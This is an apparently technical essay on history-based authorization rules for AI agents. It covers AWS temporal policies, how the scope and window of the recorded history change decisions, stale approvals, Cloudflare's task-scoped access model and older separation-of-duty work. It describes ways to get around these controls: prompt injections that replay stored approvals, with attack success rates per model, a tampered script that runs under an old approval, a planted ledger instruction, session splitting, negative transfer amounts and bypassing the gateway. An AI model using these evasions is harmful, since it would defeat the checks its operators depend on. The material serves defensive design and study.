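It is unclear whether AWS limits a session to one authorization request at a time. Its post on securing agents says it does and recommends narrow sessions for that reason. If so, a session that covers all of a user's agents would become a bottleneck. But neither AWS's documentation on temporal policies nor its page on sessions mentions the limit. The documentation's quotas cover the number of policies, the number of operators and the length of the window. The page on sessions suggests one session per user for limits that should apply across conversations,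 and it doesn't list slower decisions among the drawbacks.

The post also conflicts with the documentation on session identifiers. In the post, the gateway generates an identifier if the caller omits it, but according to the documentation it doesn't, and requests without one fail if the engine has a temporal policy. The post may therefore describe an earlier version of the service, so the one-at-a-time limit needs testing before anyone designs around it. The post also doesn't specify whether a second simultaneous request would wait or fail. Even if the limit exists, it applies only to authorization decisions, not to the tools' work afterwards, so it wouldn't make a cap on responses safe.

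### The whole log or a small state

A system can keep every event or only the values that its rules need. Deeds managed with two yes-or-no values, and many rules for agents also need little:

| Rule | Smallest record that is enough |
|---|---|
| No outside email after any earlier read | One flag |
| No outside email within 24 hours of a read | The time of the latest read |
| Refunds may never total more than $5,000 | One total |
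| Refunds may not total more than $5,000 in any 24 hours | The time and amount of each refund in the window |
| Transfers only to accounts that the agent has looked up in the last hour | Each account number and the time of its latest lookup |
| One refund per approval | For each order, the unused approvals and their times |

Small records keep decisions fast even when the history is long, and atomic updates are much easier with one total than with a long log. But a small record lacks any information that nobody thought to keep when the system started. If the company adds a rule about supplier records on Tuesday, it can't use a flag for customer records to find out which suppliers the agent looked up on Monday. Denials are also hard to explain, since a flag doesn't identify the read that set it.

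One sensible arrangement is to keep a log for audits and new rules, and to calculate the small state from it for routine decisions. If the state is lost or the rules change, the system can rebuild the state from the log.

Keeping a log creates a privacy risk. The response event for a read of a customer record may contain the record itself, so the log can become a second copy of the database that the rules should protect. InfoQ notes that tool-call histories hold sensitive data and need a retention policy, and that one customer organization's history must never reach another. AWS deletes events from a session's history after 24 hours. A system can also store less to begin with. For Rule N, the log must show that a read happened, but not what the record contained. To check that two account numbers match, the system can store a keyed fingerprint of each, which is a code calculated from the number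 with a secret key. An unkeyed fingerprint offers much less protection, because someone could calculate the codes of all possible account numbers and compare them with the stored one.

### Approvals that go stale

A correct authorization decision can become wrong before the action happens. *Assurance-Conditioned Continuous Authorization for Autonomous AI Agents* (Shajari, 2026) gives the example of a trading agent whose order waits in a queue. The system authorizes the order under "epoch 41", where an epoch is a version number that changes whenever the agent's effective authority changes. Before the order goes out, the system reduces the agent's trading limit because of new evidence, and the epoch becomes 42. A program that treats everything in the queue as approved would still submit the order. In Shajari's scheme, the enforcement point next to the broker rejects it, and the order has to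 go through full authorization again.

AWS's documentation includes a gate called a continuous precondition, which allows a transfer if the agent has recently confirmed something and no later event has invalidated the confirmation. The name is a little misleading, because the gateway evaluates the condition only when the request arrives. If the invalidating event comes while the transfer is waiting in the payment service's queue, the gate won't stop the transfer.

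Checking again just before the effect narrows the gap but may not close it, because the epoch could still change after the last check and before the broker receives the order. Ruling this out requires the check and the effect to happen in one operation, so Shajari makes the guarantee depend on the commit mechanism available. A company may be able to combine the two in its own database, but it usually can't with an outside bank or email provider.

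Version numbers can also cause false blocks. If every new event in the history changed the version, one agent's harmless read would invalidate another agent's queued refund. Shajari avoids this by changing the epoch only when the agent's effective authority changes. An optional second version number tracks the conditions on particular actions. The tests used a trading scenario with a simulated broker, so they show that one implementation can reject stale orders, but not how often such rejections would interrupt ordinary work.

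### Missing events and failures

A missing event makes a gate too strict and a forbid rule too lenient. If the system loses the record of an approval, the agent can't make a legitimate refund. If it loses the record of a read, rule N lets the agent email an outsider. Someone will probably complain about the blocked refund, but the email may go unnoticed.

Late events have similar effects. The gateway records a response shortly after the call completes, and AWS advises developers to wait for the approval's response before sending the call that depends on it. A developer may well wait to keep a workflow running, but an attacker has no reason to. If rule N matched responses, an agent could receive a customer record and email it before the response appeared in the history. Matching requests is safer if the system records the request before it allows the read.

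A crash can leave the history incomplete. If the gateway fails after the payment service makes a refund but before recording the response, the single-use approval still looks unused, and a retry could pay the customer twice. The usual protection is to send the payment service a unique identifier with each refund, so that it can recognize a repeat and refuse to pay again.

Calls that bypass the enforcement point are worse for history rules than for stateless ones. If the agent reads customer data through a direct connection to the database, no event is recorded. When the agent then sends an email through the gateway, the history contains no read, so rule N allows the email. The company therefore has to block ways around the gateway for reading data as well as for sending it, even though rule N blocks only emails.

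In AWS's product, a history can also be interrupted in the middle of a legitimate chain of calls. Temporal policies apply only if the signed token is sent with the request. AWS's own components forward the token automatically, but anything else in the chain, such as another company's gateway, needs custom code to do so. AWS also requires the gateway and all its targets to be in the same account and geographic region for the policies to control the agent's actions.

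When the history is unavailable, the system should deny the call (fail closed). It must not treat an unavailable history as an empty one. Gates would still deny everything, but rules N and B could allow calls they should deny, because an empty history shows no read and no earlier refunds. AWS rejects requests without a session identifier if the engine contains a temporal policy, which is the safe choice. Its documentation says that enforcement "fails" if a gateway lacks permission to obtain the token, which could mean that the gateway denies calls or that it lets them through unchecked.

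Failing closed can stop a lot of work if every call depends on the history. A company can reduce the disruption by checking the history only for actions that a history rule covers. During an outage, the agent could then still look up a product manual but couldn't email an outsider.

### Changing the rules during a session

When someone adds or updates a temporal policy, AWS ends all active sessions under that policy engine. The next request in an old session gets an error, and the caller has to start a new session with an empty history. AWS's reason is that the recorded history no longer matches the current rules. For instance, a new rule may need a field that older events don't have.

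This avoids decisions based on inconsistent data, but it can allow the leak in Dana's example. Suppose an agent reads the customer record at 10:00, and at noon an administrator corrects an unrelated temporal rule. The agent's work continues in a new session. At 15:00 it tries to email the record, and rule N allows it because the new history doesn't contain the read. The agent may still have the record in its working memory or in a file, since ending the policy session doesn't erase either. Rule B's total also resets to zero, and any unused approval is lost, so the agent has to ask for it again.

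A company can avoid this by ending the agent's task along with the session and starting the next one without the old data. Doing so loses the work in progress, so it makes sense to change rules when few agents are busy. A different design would keep the log and evaluate the new rules against it, treating events as suspicious if they lack a field that a new rule needs. This would preserve the read and the refund total, but it would also wrongly block some requests.

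### Losing Cedar's automated analysis

Automated tools can verify Cedar's stateless rules, an advantage that history rules give up. In *Introducing Cedar Analysis*, AWS announced Cedar Analysis, a toolkit for verifying how a set of Cedar policies behaves. AWS uses it in its agent product while developers write policies and in the control plane, which manages them. Such a tool treats the policies as logical formulas and looks for a request that would break a stated requirement. If it finds none, the requirement holds for every possible request.

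With a history rule, the answer also depends on what could have happened before the request. The true-or-false field that Cedar receives for each temporal condition doesn't show whether any sequence of events could make that condition true. Suppose one gate allows a refund only after an approval, and another allows an approval only after a refund. A tool that assumed each field could be true would report that refunds are possible, but the agent could never make one, because the history starts empty and neither action can come first.

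Checking a rule against one recorded history only requires searching a finite list of events. Proving something about all possible histories is much harder, and for first-order temporal logic in general, no algorithm can settle every such question. Restrictions such as AWS's 24-hour window might make some of these questions manageable, but Cedar's tools don't support temporal conditions.

The policies in AWS's own post on securing agents show why this loss matters. The post describes a banking agent that may not trade more than $60,000 in one session. One `permit` rule allows trades while the total is below that cap, and another allows any trade under $25,000 without an approval. Because one applicable `permit` is enough, an agent with both rules could keep making $15,000 trades after reaching the cap. The total also counts amounts from price lookups instead of trades. A `forbid` rule on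 the total of trade requests would fix both problems.

AWS's tool for translating written policies into Dogwood checks only whether a rule is well formed and whether the names in it exist. AWS leaves it to the policy's owner to confirm that the rule means what they intended. For the banking agent, a simple test would have found the flaw in the two `permit` rules: making trades of $15,000 until the total passed $60,000, then checking whether the next one went through.

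## What a longer or shorter history does to each kind of rule

A rule's scope determines which events in the record should count when an agent proposes a new action. The record alone doesn't determine this, even if it is complete and accurate.

### Scope as a filter

Let *H* be the full record. Each event *e* in it has a time *t*ₑ and several keys: the task, the originating request and the principal it belongs to. When an agent proposes a call *a* at time *T*, the filter keeps

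*h* = {*e* in *H* : *k*(*e*) = *k*(*a*) and *T* − *t*ₑ ≤ *w*}

where *k* is the key that the rule uses and *w* is the length of its window. Without a time limit, the filter works by key alone and might keep everything agents have ever done for Dana. Without a key, it works by time alone and might keep everything anyone's agents did in the last 24 hours. A colleague's read of a customer record could then stop Dana's agent from emailing a supplier. "Dana's last 24 hours" uses both a key and a time limit.

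Some of these histories contain others. If every task comes from one originating request and every request from one principal, a task's history lies inside its request's history, which lies inside the principal's. Dana's last 24 hours also lie inside her full history. But a request's history and a 24-hour window don't necessarily contain each other, because the window can include events from other requests, and a request that takes three days to complete includes events older than 24 hours.

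### Wider histories tighten prohibitions and loosen gates

Suppose a condition *c* is true whenever the history contains at least one event of a certain kind, such as a read of a customer record. If a history *h* contains such an event, so does any larger history *h*′ that includes all of *h*:

if *h* ⊆ *h*′ and *c*(*h*) is true, then *c*(*h*′) is true

If *c* is true on a history, it stays true on any larger history that contains it, a property called monotonicity. A forbid rule denies a call when *c* is true, so it denies at least as many calls when its scope is widened to include more history. A gate permits a call when *c* is true, so widening its scope permits at least as many.

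The argument also applies to ordered series, because extra events in between don't undo a match. It applies to counts and to sums of amounts that can't be negative, because adding events never lowers them. Of the eight forms of rule described earlier, five get stricter as the history grows: forbidden pairs, forbidden series, mutual exclusions, count limits and running totals. Prerequisites and allowed sequences built from them get more lenient.

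The two kinds of rule therefore fail in opposite ways. If the scope is too narrow, a forbid rule misses leaks and a gate requires the same approval repeatedly. If the scope is too wide, a forbid rule blocks actions it should allow and a gate accepts an approval given for a different purpose.

A longer history can loosen a rule if one more event could change "deny" to "allow", and tighten it if one more event could do the reverse. The keyword at the start of the rule doesn't show which will happen. In one of AWS's banking examples, a `forbid` rule blocks refunds above $500 unless a supervisor has approved the charge in the last 30 minutes. That rule works as a gate, because finding an approval removes the block. Another example from AWS is a `permit` rule for transfers that applies only while the session's total over 24 hours is below $60,000. Extra transfers in the history can only take that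 permission away.

The result compares single decisions on two given histories and doesn't extend to whole runs, because a denial changes what happens later. Suppose Dana's agents have refunded $2,000 under Q1 and then try to refund $4,000 and $2,000, in that order, under Q2. The cap is $5,000, and denied attempts don't count toward it. With request scope, the $4,000 refund passes and the $2,000 one fails. With the wider principal scope, the $4,000 refund fails because the total would be $6,000, and the $2,000 refund that request scope denied then passes.

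### Rules that can move either way

A wider history can make a gate stricter when the gate requires that something has not happened. For example, a single-use approval requires that no refund has happened since the approval. Suppose a manager approves a refund in one task, and a sub-agent in another task under the same request then refunds the same order. With task scope, the first task's history doesn't include that refund, so the approval still counts as unused and the first task's agent can pay the customer a second time. With request scope, the history includes the refund, so the system denies the second payment.

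Request scope can also make the same gate more lenient. If the first task has used its approval and a manager then approves another refund in the second task, the first task's agent can use that new approval.

The strictest version of this gate would look for approvals in a narrow history, which can only remove reasons to allow the payment, and for refunds in a wide one, which can only add reasons to deny it. It would wrongly block the payment whenever the refund in the other task had its own approval.

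A wider history can also raise or lower a total if some events subtract from it. Suppose rule B subtracts refunds that the bank has reversed. An agent has refunded $4,000 in its task, and a separate bookkeeping task has recorded the reversal of $2,000 of that. The agent now tries to refund another $2,000. Under task scope, the total would be $6,000, so the rule denies the refund. Under request scope, the history includes the reversal, so the total would be $4,000 and the rule allows the refund. If the rule ignored reversals, widening the scope would again tighten the cap, but the company would block some refunds that it can afford.

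Negative amounts cause a similar problem. The sample transfer tool in AWS's documentation declares its amount as an integer, which can be negative. Unless the tool or another rule rejects negative numbers, an agent could request a transfer of −$2,000 to make room under the cap.

### The six steps under four scopes

If refunds also need an approval, the actions taken for Dana show both directions. Suppose a manager approved refunds for the complaint at 10:03 on Monday, during T1, and the approval can cover several refunds. Suppose also that the refunds at steps 2 and 4 went through. Each column below shows the result of applying one rule alone.

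| Scope | Step 3: email the record to an outsider (rule N) | Step 5: email a partner (rule N) | Step 6: refund $2,000 (rule B) | Step 6: refund $2,000 (approval gate) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Task | Allow | Allow | Allow, total $2,000 | Deny |
| Originating request | Deny | Allow | Allow, total $2,000 | Deny |
| Principal | Deny | Deny | Deny, total $6,000 | Allow |
| Dana's last 24 hours | Deny | Deny | Deny, total $6,000 | Allow |

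Task scope misses the leak at step 3 because the read happened in T1 and the email comes in T2. Request scope catches the leak because both tasks come from Q1, and it allows the harmless partner email at step 5. The two wider scopes also catch the leak, but they block the partner email.

At step 6, widening the scope from request to principal reverses both answers. Rule B now denies the step because Monday's refunds count. The approval gate now allows it because Monday's approval counts, even though the manager approved refunds for a complaint unrelated to Q2.

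The last two rows match only because of the timing. If steps 5 and 6 had come after 10:05 on Tuesday, the read and the first refund would have fallen outside the 24-hour window, and rules N and B would have allowed both steps. Under principal scope, the rules would block both steps no matter how late they came.

None of the four scopes is right for every rule. Suppose the company means its cap to apply per employee per day, and the manager's approval to cover only the complaint. The right answers are then "deny" at step 3, "allow" at step 5 and "deny" at step 6 under both rules. No row has that pattern, and a different window wouldn't produce it. Step 5 comes exactly 23 hours after the read and step 6 exactly 23 hours after the first refund, so any single window on Dana's history includes both of those Monday events or neither. The right answers require a window that includes the refund for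 rule B but excludes the read for rule N.

### Old approvals and later attacks

Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) measured how much more a gate permits when the history is longer. In *When Consent Outlives Context*, they studied coding agents that remember a user's approvals after the task ends. They call these approvals residual authority, and call an attack that uses them residual-authority replay.

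Of eight agents whose source code was examined, four (Codex, Gemini CLI, Goose and OpenCode) could turn a user's approval into a stored rule that let later actions through without asking. Gemini CLI stored only the command's name, so approving a permissions change on one file also approved the same command for any other file. Goose stored only the tool's name, so approving one shell command approved all of them.

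The researchers then built up approvals from ordinary tasks in Terminal-Bench, a benchmark of command-line work, and measured what share of the actions that would have needed approval at the start now ran without a prompt. In Goose, the share was 100% after one task. In Gemini CLI, it rose from 12% after one task to 84% after 64. It reached only 12% in Codex and 11% in OpenCode, which both stored more of each command.

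The main experiment used 508 attacks from AgentDojo, a benchmark that tests whether prompt injections can make an agent do something harmful in simulated banking, Slack, travel and office environments. A fixed authorization layer around the tools allowed any type of operation that the current task legitimately needed or that earlier harmless tasks had used. Any other operation with a side effect needed a new approval, which the agent never received.

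For each attack, the researchers generated a stream of harmless tasks without checking whether those tasks would help the attacker. They ran the attack with the first 0, 1, 2, 4, 8, 16, 32 and 64 tasks of the stream as its history. Each longer history therefore contained all the shorter ones, which is necessary for the monotonicity argument. The table gives the attack success rate for five of the eight lengths.

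| Model | 0 tasks | 1 task | 4 tasks | 16 tasks | 64 tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 0% | 7.2% | 15.8% | 26.5% | 35.1% |
| GPT-4.1 | 0% | 5.3% | 13.6% | 23.2% | 27.9% |
| Qwen3-14B | 0% | 4.2% | 10.1% | 19.3% | 23.7% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 0% | 4.7% | 7.1% | 10.2% | 11.4% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0.2% | 0.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

The 95% confidence interval for the increase after 64 tasks was 30.6 to 39.5 percentage points for Gemini and 7.8 to 15.6 for DeepSeek, so neither increase is likely to be due to chance.

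To find out whether the models or the permissions had changed, Zhang and colleagues split the success rate into three factors:

P(success) = P(attempt) × P(runs without asking, given an attempt) × P(success, given that it runs)

The rise comes from the second factor, which went from 0% with no history to between 98% and 100% after 64 tasks, by which point the earlier work had used almost every type of operation the attacks needed. The models did not consistently attempt the harmful action more often as the history grew. Gemini's attempts fell from 90% of cases to 48%, yet its success rate rose by more than any other model's. Claude attempted only one harmful action at each length, so its zeros are due to the model's behaviour and are almost no evidence about the gate.

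The attack success rate against DeepSeek fell from 13.4% after 32 tasks to 11.4% after 64, although the stored approvals could only have grown. This is consistent with the monotonicity argument, which applies to the decision on a given action. The model may try different actions between runs, and an action that runs may still fail to achieve the attacker's goal.

### Narrower matches and shorter histories

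A company can tighten a gate without shortening its history by making each approval match fewer actions. Zhang and colleagues kept the 64-task history fixed and compared six policies:

| What a stored approval covers | Gemini | GPT-4.1 | Qwen | DeepSeek |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The same type of operation | 35.1% | 27.9% | 23.7% | 11.4% |
| The same operation in the same area, such as an email domain | 11.6% | 8.8% | 9.6% | 1.6% |
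| The same operation on the same resource, such as one recipient | 2.6% | 2.9% | 3.9% | 1.2% |
| Progent: a policy written for the current task | 0.9% | 0.4% | 0% | 0.8% |
| PAuth: only the exact actions the current task justifies | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| No reuse of earlier approvals | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

Requiring the same resource removes most of the effect, but not all. In an earlier task, the user may have had a good reason to approve an email to the same recipient the attacker now wants to reach, and the match doesn't check that reason. Llama and Claude stayed at or near zero throughout.

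PAuth's zeros follow from the design of AgentDojo. In every case, the harmful action lies outside what the current task legitimately requires, so a policy limited to the current task blocks it. The comparison also included only PAuth's limit to the current task, not its tracking of where arguments come from. For Progent, it used only the policy that a language model wrote at the start of the task, without Progent's later updates. The comparison shows that old approvals caused the extra attacks, but it doesn't measure how often these policies would interrupt a user who needs the same action in a new task.

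Precise matching is weaker still when the approved action stays the same but its effect changes. A test of the approval systems of Codex, Gemini CLI and Goose used 55 Terminal-Bench cases, each repeated five times with and without stored approvals. In this test, the earlier tasks were chosen so that their approvals would cover the later action. Something that the action relied on was then changed, such as the program behind a command or the contents of a script. Stored approvals raised the attack success rate by an average of 24.9 percentage points.

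In one Goose case, a user permanently approved the shell tool so that the agent could run a benchmark script. Someone later added a line to the script that created a marker file, a harmless stand-in for an attack. With the stored approval, Goose ran the changed script without asking, and the marker appeared in all five repetitions. Without it, Goose asked for permission, the test software refused, and no marker appeared. Codex's more specific rules left much less room for such attacks, but changing a script's contents still raised the attack success rate by 30 percentage points in the two cases of that kind.

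These results probably overstate how much a new approval request would help in practice, because every request in the AgentDojo tests and the Goose case was refused. A real user who sees a familiar command may well approve it again, so Zhang and colleagues recommend that the new request show what has changed.

*Lingering Authority* (Santos-Grueiro, 2026) isolated the effect of ending an approval earlier. Its system, PORTICO, gives a coding agent temporary access for one part of a task and withdraws it when that part is finished. The paper compared PORTICO with a system that granted the same access at the same moments but never withdrew it. Both completed the same tasks and made the same decisions up to the withdrawal. After that, PORTICO rejected all ten attempts to reuse old access, while the other system allowed all ten. The test is small, but it suggests that a gate can use a history shorter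 than the task without making the agent less useful, if the system can detect when each part of the task has ended.

An approval can also go out of date when the agent changes. *Are You Still the Agent I Authorized?* (2026) examines whether an authorization is still valid after a change to the model, its memory or the agents it delegates to. A user who confirms every action can reconsider this at each step, but access granted for a whole session continues without another check. A gate could add the agent's version to the filter as a key, so that approvals given to the old version no longer count after an update.

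### A scope for each rule

A company should therefore set the scope separately for each rule. Dana's company could apply rule N and the approval gate to the originating request, and rule B to each employee's last 24 hours. That combination gives the right answer at steps 3, 5 and 6. It requires each event to include all the keys and each rule to specify which one it uses.

AWS's product offers only part of this. Its rules can use different time windows and match different fields, but they all use the history of a single session. AWS acknowledges that no rule, however it is worded, can enforce a limit across a customer's concurrent sessions.

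A company therefore can't choose a different key for each rule when the whole rule set shares one session identifier, although AWS doesn't describe the limitation in these terms. If each originating request gets its own session, rule N works, but rule B can't take Monday's refunds into account on Tuesday. If all of Dana's work shares a session, rule B works, but rule N blocks the partner email. A six-hour window on rule N would fix this example only because the partner email came the next morning. If Dana had asked for it on Monday afternoon, rule N would still have blocked it.

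As a workaround, the company could put all of Dana's work in one session and add the originating request's identifier to every tool's arguments, so that rule N could match on it. The enforcement point would have to write the identifier itself, because the agent normally fills in a tool's arguments, and an agent under an attacker's influence could supply a new identifier to hide the earlier read.

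## History limited to one task or session

With task scope, a rule depends only on what has happened in the current task. Dana's agent can email a partner on Tuesday even if another agent read a customer record for her on Monday. The history is short, so checks take little compute. Denials are also easier to understand. Dana can recognize a reason like "this task opened a customer record at 10:00" because she asked for that work. With a wider scope, the reason might be something an agent did the day before for a purpose she has forgotten.

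Rules against combining permissions can block a lot of harmless work when they ignore what the task is doing. *Empirical Evaluation of Task-Based Permission Scoping Architecture for AI Agents* (Noyan, 2026) tested three rules that applied to everything a department's agents had permission to do. One rule barred any agent that could read uploaded files from making web requests. Among 600 synthetic office tasks, the rules blocked 9 of 150 legitimate tasks in engineering (6%), 20 of 90 in security (22%) and 28 of 90 in data and analytics (31%). Of these 57 blocked tasks, 56 did not use both permissions in the pair that blocked them.

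A rule that blocks one permission only after a task has used the other would in principle allow those 56 tasks, but Noyan did not test it. The result supports judging a task by what it does, but doesn't show that the history of one task works better than, for example, the history of a whole request.

### Vouchers that carry their own history

Companies tied history to single pieces of work long before they had agents. Separation of duty is the principle that no one person should control every step of a payment. In the example that Sandhu (1990) uses in *Separation of Duties in Computerized Information Systems*, a clerk prepares a voucher, a supervisor approves it and a different clerk issues the payment. His notation, which dates from Sandhu's *Transaction control expressions for separation of duties* (1988), attaches the rule to the voucher itself:

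```
prepare • clerk;
approve • supervisor;
issue • clerk;
```

When Tom prepares the voucher, the first line of the expression becomes "prepare • Tom". When Dick approves it, the second becomes "approve • Dick". All the names must differ, so the system rejects Tom if he then tries to issue the payment. Once every step is done, the expression that began as a rule is a complete history of the voucher.

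Tom may still issue payments on vouchers that other people prepared. Nash and Poland (1990), in *Some Conundrums Concerning Separation of Duty*, give the general rule that a user may perform a transaction on an item if the user has permission for that type of transaction and has performed no other transaction on that item. They describe purchasing officers who help enter invoices when there is a backlog but never verify an invoice they entered. A rule that gave each person one fixed job would stop the officers from helping.

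The history fits on the voucher because a voucher rarely goes through more than a dozen steps. An account, by contrast, may receive hundreds of debits and credits from a few dozen clerks, and Sandhu warns that requiring a different person for each one would "paralyze" the organization. In his design, accounts change only as a side effect of steps on vouchers, so the checks on the vouchers protect the accounts too. The voucher's history is not always enough, however, because a supervisor who created an account shouldn't approve payments from it, and that fact is in the account's record.

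False blocks were already a concern in 1990. For example, if the only supervisor on duty prepared a voucher during the lunch break, he can't approve it. He can void the voucher and start a new one, or a clerk can take over responsibility for the first step. Nash and Poland warn that if the rules allow no such solution, staff will break them, for instance by borrowing passwords.

Voiding a voucher is safe because its replacement needs all the signatures again. Restarting an agent's task is riskier because the agent may still have what it read before the restart. Someone also has to decide where an agent's task begins and ends, whereas a voucher has clear limits.

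### Who sets the boundary

A user can set the limits of a task by making a specific request. *Beyond OAuth* (2026) describes PAuth, which gives an agent only the authority that the user's request implies and leaves no permission in place afterwards. This suits a request such as "pay this invoice" better than one such as "keep on top of complaints", which has no obvious end.

An application can set the boundary of a task or session by giving related calls the same session identifier. Its developer knows when a user opens a new chat, but one chat may cover several unrelated matters. The dispatcher, the component that starts an agent on a piece of work, can also set the boundary, and it can do so before the agent reads anything an attacker might have written.

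The agent shouldn't decide when a task ends, even though it may know best whether its work is finished. If it could end one task and begin another, a prompt injection could make it do so just after it had read a customer record, and rule N would start again with an empty history.

The right boundary may also fall within a task. *Are You Still the Agent I Authorized?* lists a change of task phase among the events that may invalidate an old authorization. For Dana's complaint, the phase might change when the agent stops investigating and starts paying.

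### Session identifiers in AWS's product

AWS leaves the decision to the application, which generates the session identifier. AWS compares four ways of doing this:

| Session | When the identifier changes | Advantage | Drawback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Per request | With every request | Requests are independent | History rules have nothing to check |
| Per task | With each piece of work, such as one order | Suits work with several steps | The application has to track which task each call belongs to |
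| Per conversation | With each new conversation | Limits reset at a point that users understand | The agent needs a new session to get fresh limits |
| Per user | Never | Limits cover all of a user's conversations | Unrelated tasks share the same limits |

AWS recommends starting with one session per conversation. It advises against sharing one session among all users, because their actions would count toward each other's limits.

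In one of AWS's examples, a banking agent may make three transfers per session, and the policy denies the fourth. The comparison counts it as an advantage that the limit resets in the next conversation, but AWS's security notes warn that the caller supplies the session identifier, so a caller who starts a new session also starts a new count. Ten sessions would allow 30 transfers. The limit can stop an agent stuck in a loop within one conversation, but not a caller who keeps opening new ones.

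An agent inside AWS's runtime can't easily do this, because a signed token carries the original identifier through later calls. But the application that makes the first call can still choose any identifier. A company that wants a firm limit should have a trusted component issue the identifiers and reject any others.

The gateway combines the identifier with the caller's authenticated identity. Two users who send the same identifier therefore get separate histories, so one can't use up the other's limit. Presumably, two agents that log in under different identities also get separate histories, even if they are working on the same task. If a gateway doesn't authenticate its callers, all callers who send the same identifier share one history, and AWS calls temporal policies on such a gateway "advisory only".

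The application also determines when a task ends. AWS has no command for closing a session, which expires 24 hours after its last activity. If a developer reuses an identifier for the next task, earlier events still count, as long as they are within the rule's time window.

### Cloudflare's Agent Access Model

Cloudflare, which sells network and security services, has published a design that sets the boundary at dispatch. Silverlock's *The Agent Access Model* treats one run of an agent on one task as the unit of control, and calls all the work in that run the task execution graph. A new graph begins when the same software takes on a different task, responds to another event or runs again the next day. One instruction from a person may start several graphs, so a graph can cover less than the original request.

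Before the agent starts, the system calculates a capability ceiling, which is the most the task may ever do:

ceiling = task template ∩ authority of whoever started the task ∩ authority of the agent service

A template lists the permitted actions for one kind of task, such as reading three tables and posting to one channel, so a company needs one template for each kind of task, not one for each run. The authorization system then applies any further limits set by the resource owners and the customer organization. The agent's credential names the agent, the principal and the task, and it expires no later than the task does.

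Ceilings are hard to set correctly. In Noyan's tests, a classifier predicted the permissions each task needed from its description. Combined with department limits, it removed 84% of agents' permissions, weighted by risk, compared with 28% for the department limits alone. But the combination left 23 of the 100 test tasks without a permission they needed. Silverlock's design includes a review of the logs for permissions that tasks never use and for denials that coincide with failed work. A policy owner decides on any change, which applies only to future tasks. Repeated denials are not enough to justify a wider template, since an attacker could cause them.

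A ceiling alone is stateless and can't stop harmful combinations, so the Trust Ratchet removes capabilities during the task. The policy lists protected events, such as reading a certain database, and specifies what the task may still do after each one. If *C* is the set of current capabilities and *K*ₑ is the set that the policy keeps after event *e*, then

new *C* = old *C* ∩ *K*ₑ

This has the same form as Abadi and Fournet's rule for running code, except that nothing can restore a lost capability during the task.

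The order of events is important. When an agent requests protected data, the system does the following:

1. The harness, the software that runs the agent and handles its tool calls, holds the response where the model can't read it.
2. The system records the task's new, more restricted state, and it processes such updates one at a time.
3. Every enforcement point stops using the old state, clears any saved decisions and confirms the new version. The harness cancels earlier calls or lets them finish, and the network controls close open connections or authorize them again.
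4. Once all the confirmations have arrived, the harness gives the data to the agent.

If any confirmation is missing, the agent doesn't get the data. If the system must examine a response to tell whether it is sensitive, the harness holds the whole response until it has been classified and the state has changed.

The Dogwood version of rule N lets the agent read the record and blocks emails when the agent tries to send them. It could not control an outside connection that was already open. The ratchet closes such connections before the agent receives protected data. With the ratchet, however, each protected read that changes the state has to wait for every enforcement point, and one unresponsive component can stop the task.

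### The nightly reconciliation

Silverlock illustrates the model with an agent that compares a payment processor's report with two company ledgers every night and posts a summary to the finance team.

At dispatch, the system sets the agent's maximum permissions, which expire after ten minutes. The agent may fetch the processor's report, read the two ledgers, open a support case with the vendor and post one kind of message to the finance channel. It has no general tool for web requests or messages.

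The agent then fetches the report, which the policy classifies as protected. Before releasing the report, the system moves the task from the "Baseline" state to "Restricted". The agent loses access to the processor and to vendor support, but it can still read the ledgers and post to finance.

One of the ledgers contains a planted instruction to attach the full account history to a support case, and the agent tries to follow it. The harness rejects the call because the restricted state doesn't allow support cases, although the original ceiling did. The network controls separately block a direct connection to the same destination.

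The agent can still post to the finance channel, so the design also limits what it can post there. A trusted program stores the result in a fixed format with fields for a status and some totals but no free text. The agent receives an identifier for the stored result and can only ask the system to post that result.

In this example, the restriction can also block legitimate work. The vendor-support tool is meant for handling exceptions, but the agent loses access to it before comparing the report with the ledgers. If the comparison reveals a genuine error by the processor, the agent can't report it to support within the same task. Silverlock acknowledges that a broad policy will deny harmless actions as well as harmful ones. The model is a reference architecture, and the paper doesn't measure how many attacks it would stop or how much work it would block.

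A person can approve a risky action if the ceiling already includes it and the ratchet hasn't removed it. But nobody can lift the restricted state of a running task. Any work that needs a lost capability has to start as a new task with its own authorization.

### Starting again with protected data

If new tasks always began with full capabilities, starting one would be an easy way around the ratchet. Silverlock therefore requires protected data to enter a new task only as an input classified at least as strictly as its source. The new task then starts in the corresponding restricted state, unless someone authorized to lower the classification has done so.

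The system checks a task's inputs before it enables any tools, credentials or network access. These inputs include the first prompt, restored memory and anything transferred from another task. If the system can't classify an input, the task starts restricted or doesn't start.

In Dana's example, this would correct the main error of task scope. T2 receives the customer record that the agent read in T1, so it starts restricted and can't email the record to an outsider at step 3. T3 receives no customer data, so the partner email at step 5 is allowed. Rule N gives the right result at both steps, even though neither task's history includes the read in T1.

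### Splitting work across tasks

Classified inputs work for rule N because a leak requires data to pass from one task to the next. They don't help with rule B, because an agent that refunds $5,000 in one task can refund another $5,000 in the next without any data from the first. If every task has its own $5,000 cap, *n* tasks can pay out up to $5,000 × *n*.

One solution is to divide the allowance before the tasks start. The dispatcher could give T1 $2,000 of the $5,000 and T2 the remaining $3,000, so that their combined refunds stay under the cap. The dispatcher would have to track the total itself, and one task might run out of money while another had some left. APC takes a related approach within a session, where a sub-agent inherits the amount of the budget its parent has already used.

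Gates are less exposed to splitting, because a new task starts without the old one's approvals. The single-use approval discussed earlier is the exception.

APC shows the same difference between prohibitions and approvals. Muruaga's threat model assumes that an adversary can't operate across sessions, so his soundness theorem covers only what happens within one session. APC blocked 23 of the 24 attack variants he designed to reach prohibited outcomes. The one that succeeded split a read and a send between two sessions. APC did block the reuse of an approval from another session, because each approval is valid only in the session it was issued for. Muruaga lists session splitting as a known limitation, and preventing it would require a lasting record of how sessions are connected.

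Many other systems have the same limit. *Cross-Session Threats in AI Agents* (2026), a paper on detection, describes existing defenses and benchmarks as all limited to single sessions.

Work can be split across tasks or sessions without an attacker. Dana may close a chat at lunchtime and continue in a new one, or a developer may create a separate task for each stage of a complaint. Outsiders can also affect the number of tasks if their messages start new ones. If every incoming complaint starts a task with its own refund cap, a customer who sends five complaints gets five caps.

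### Files and memory that outlive the task

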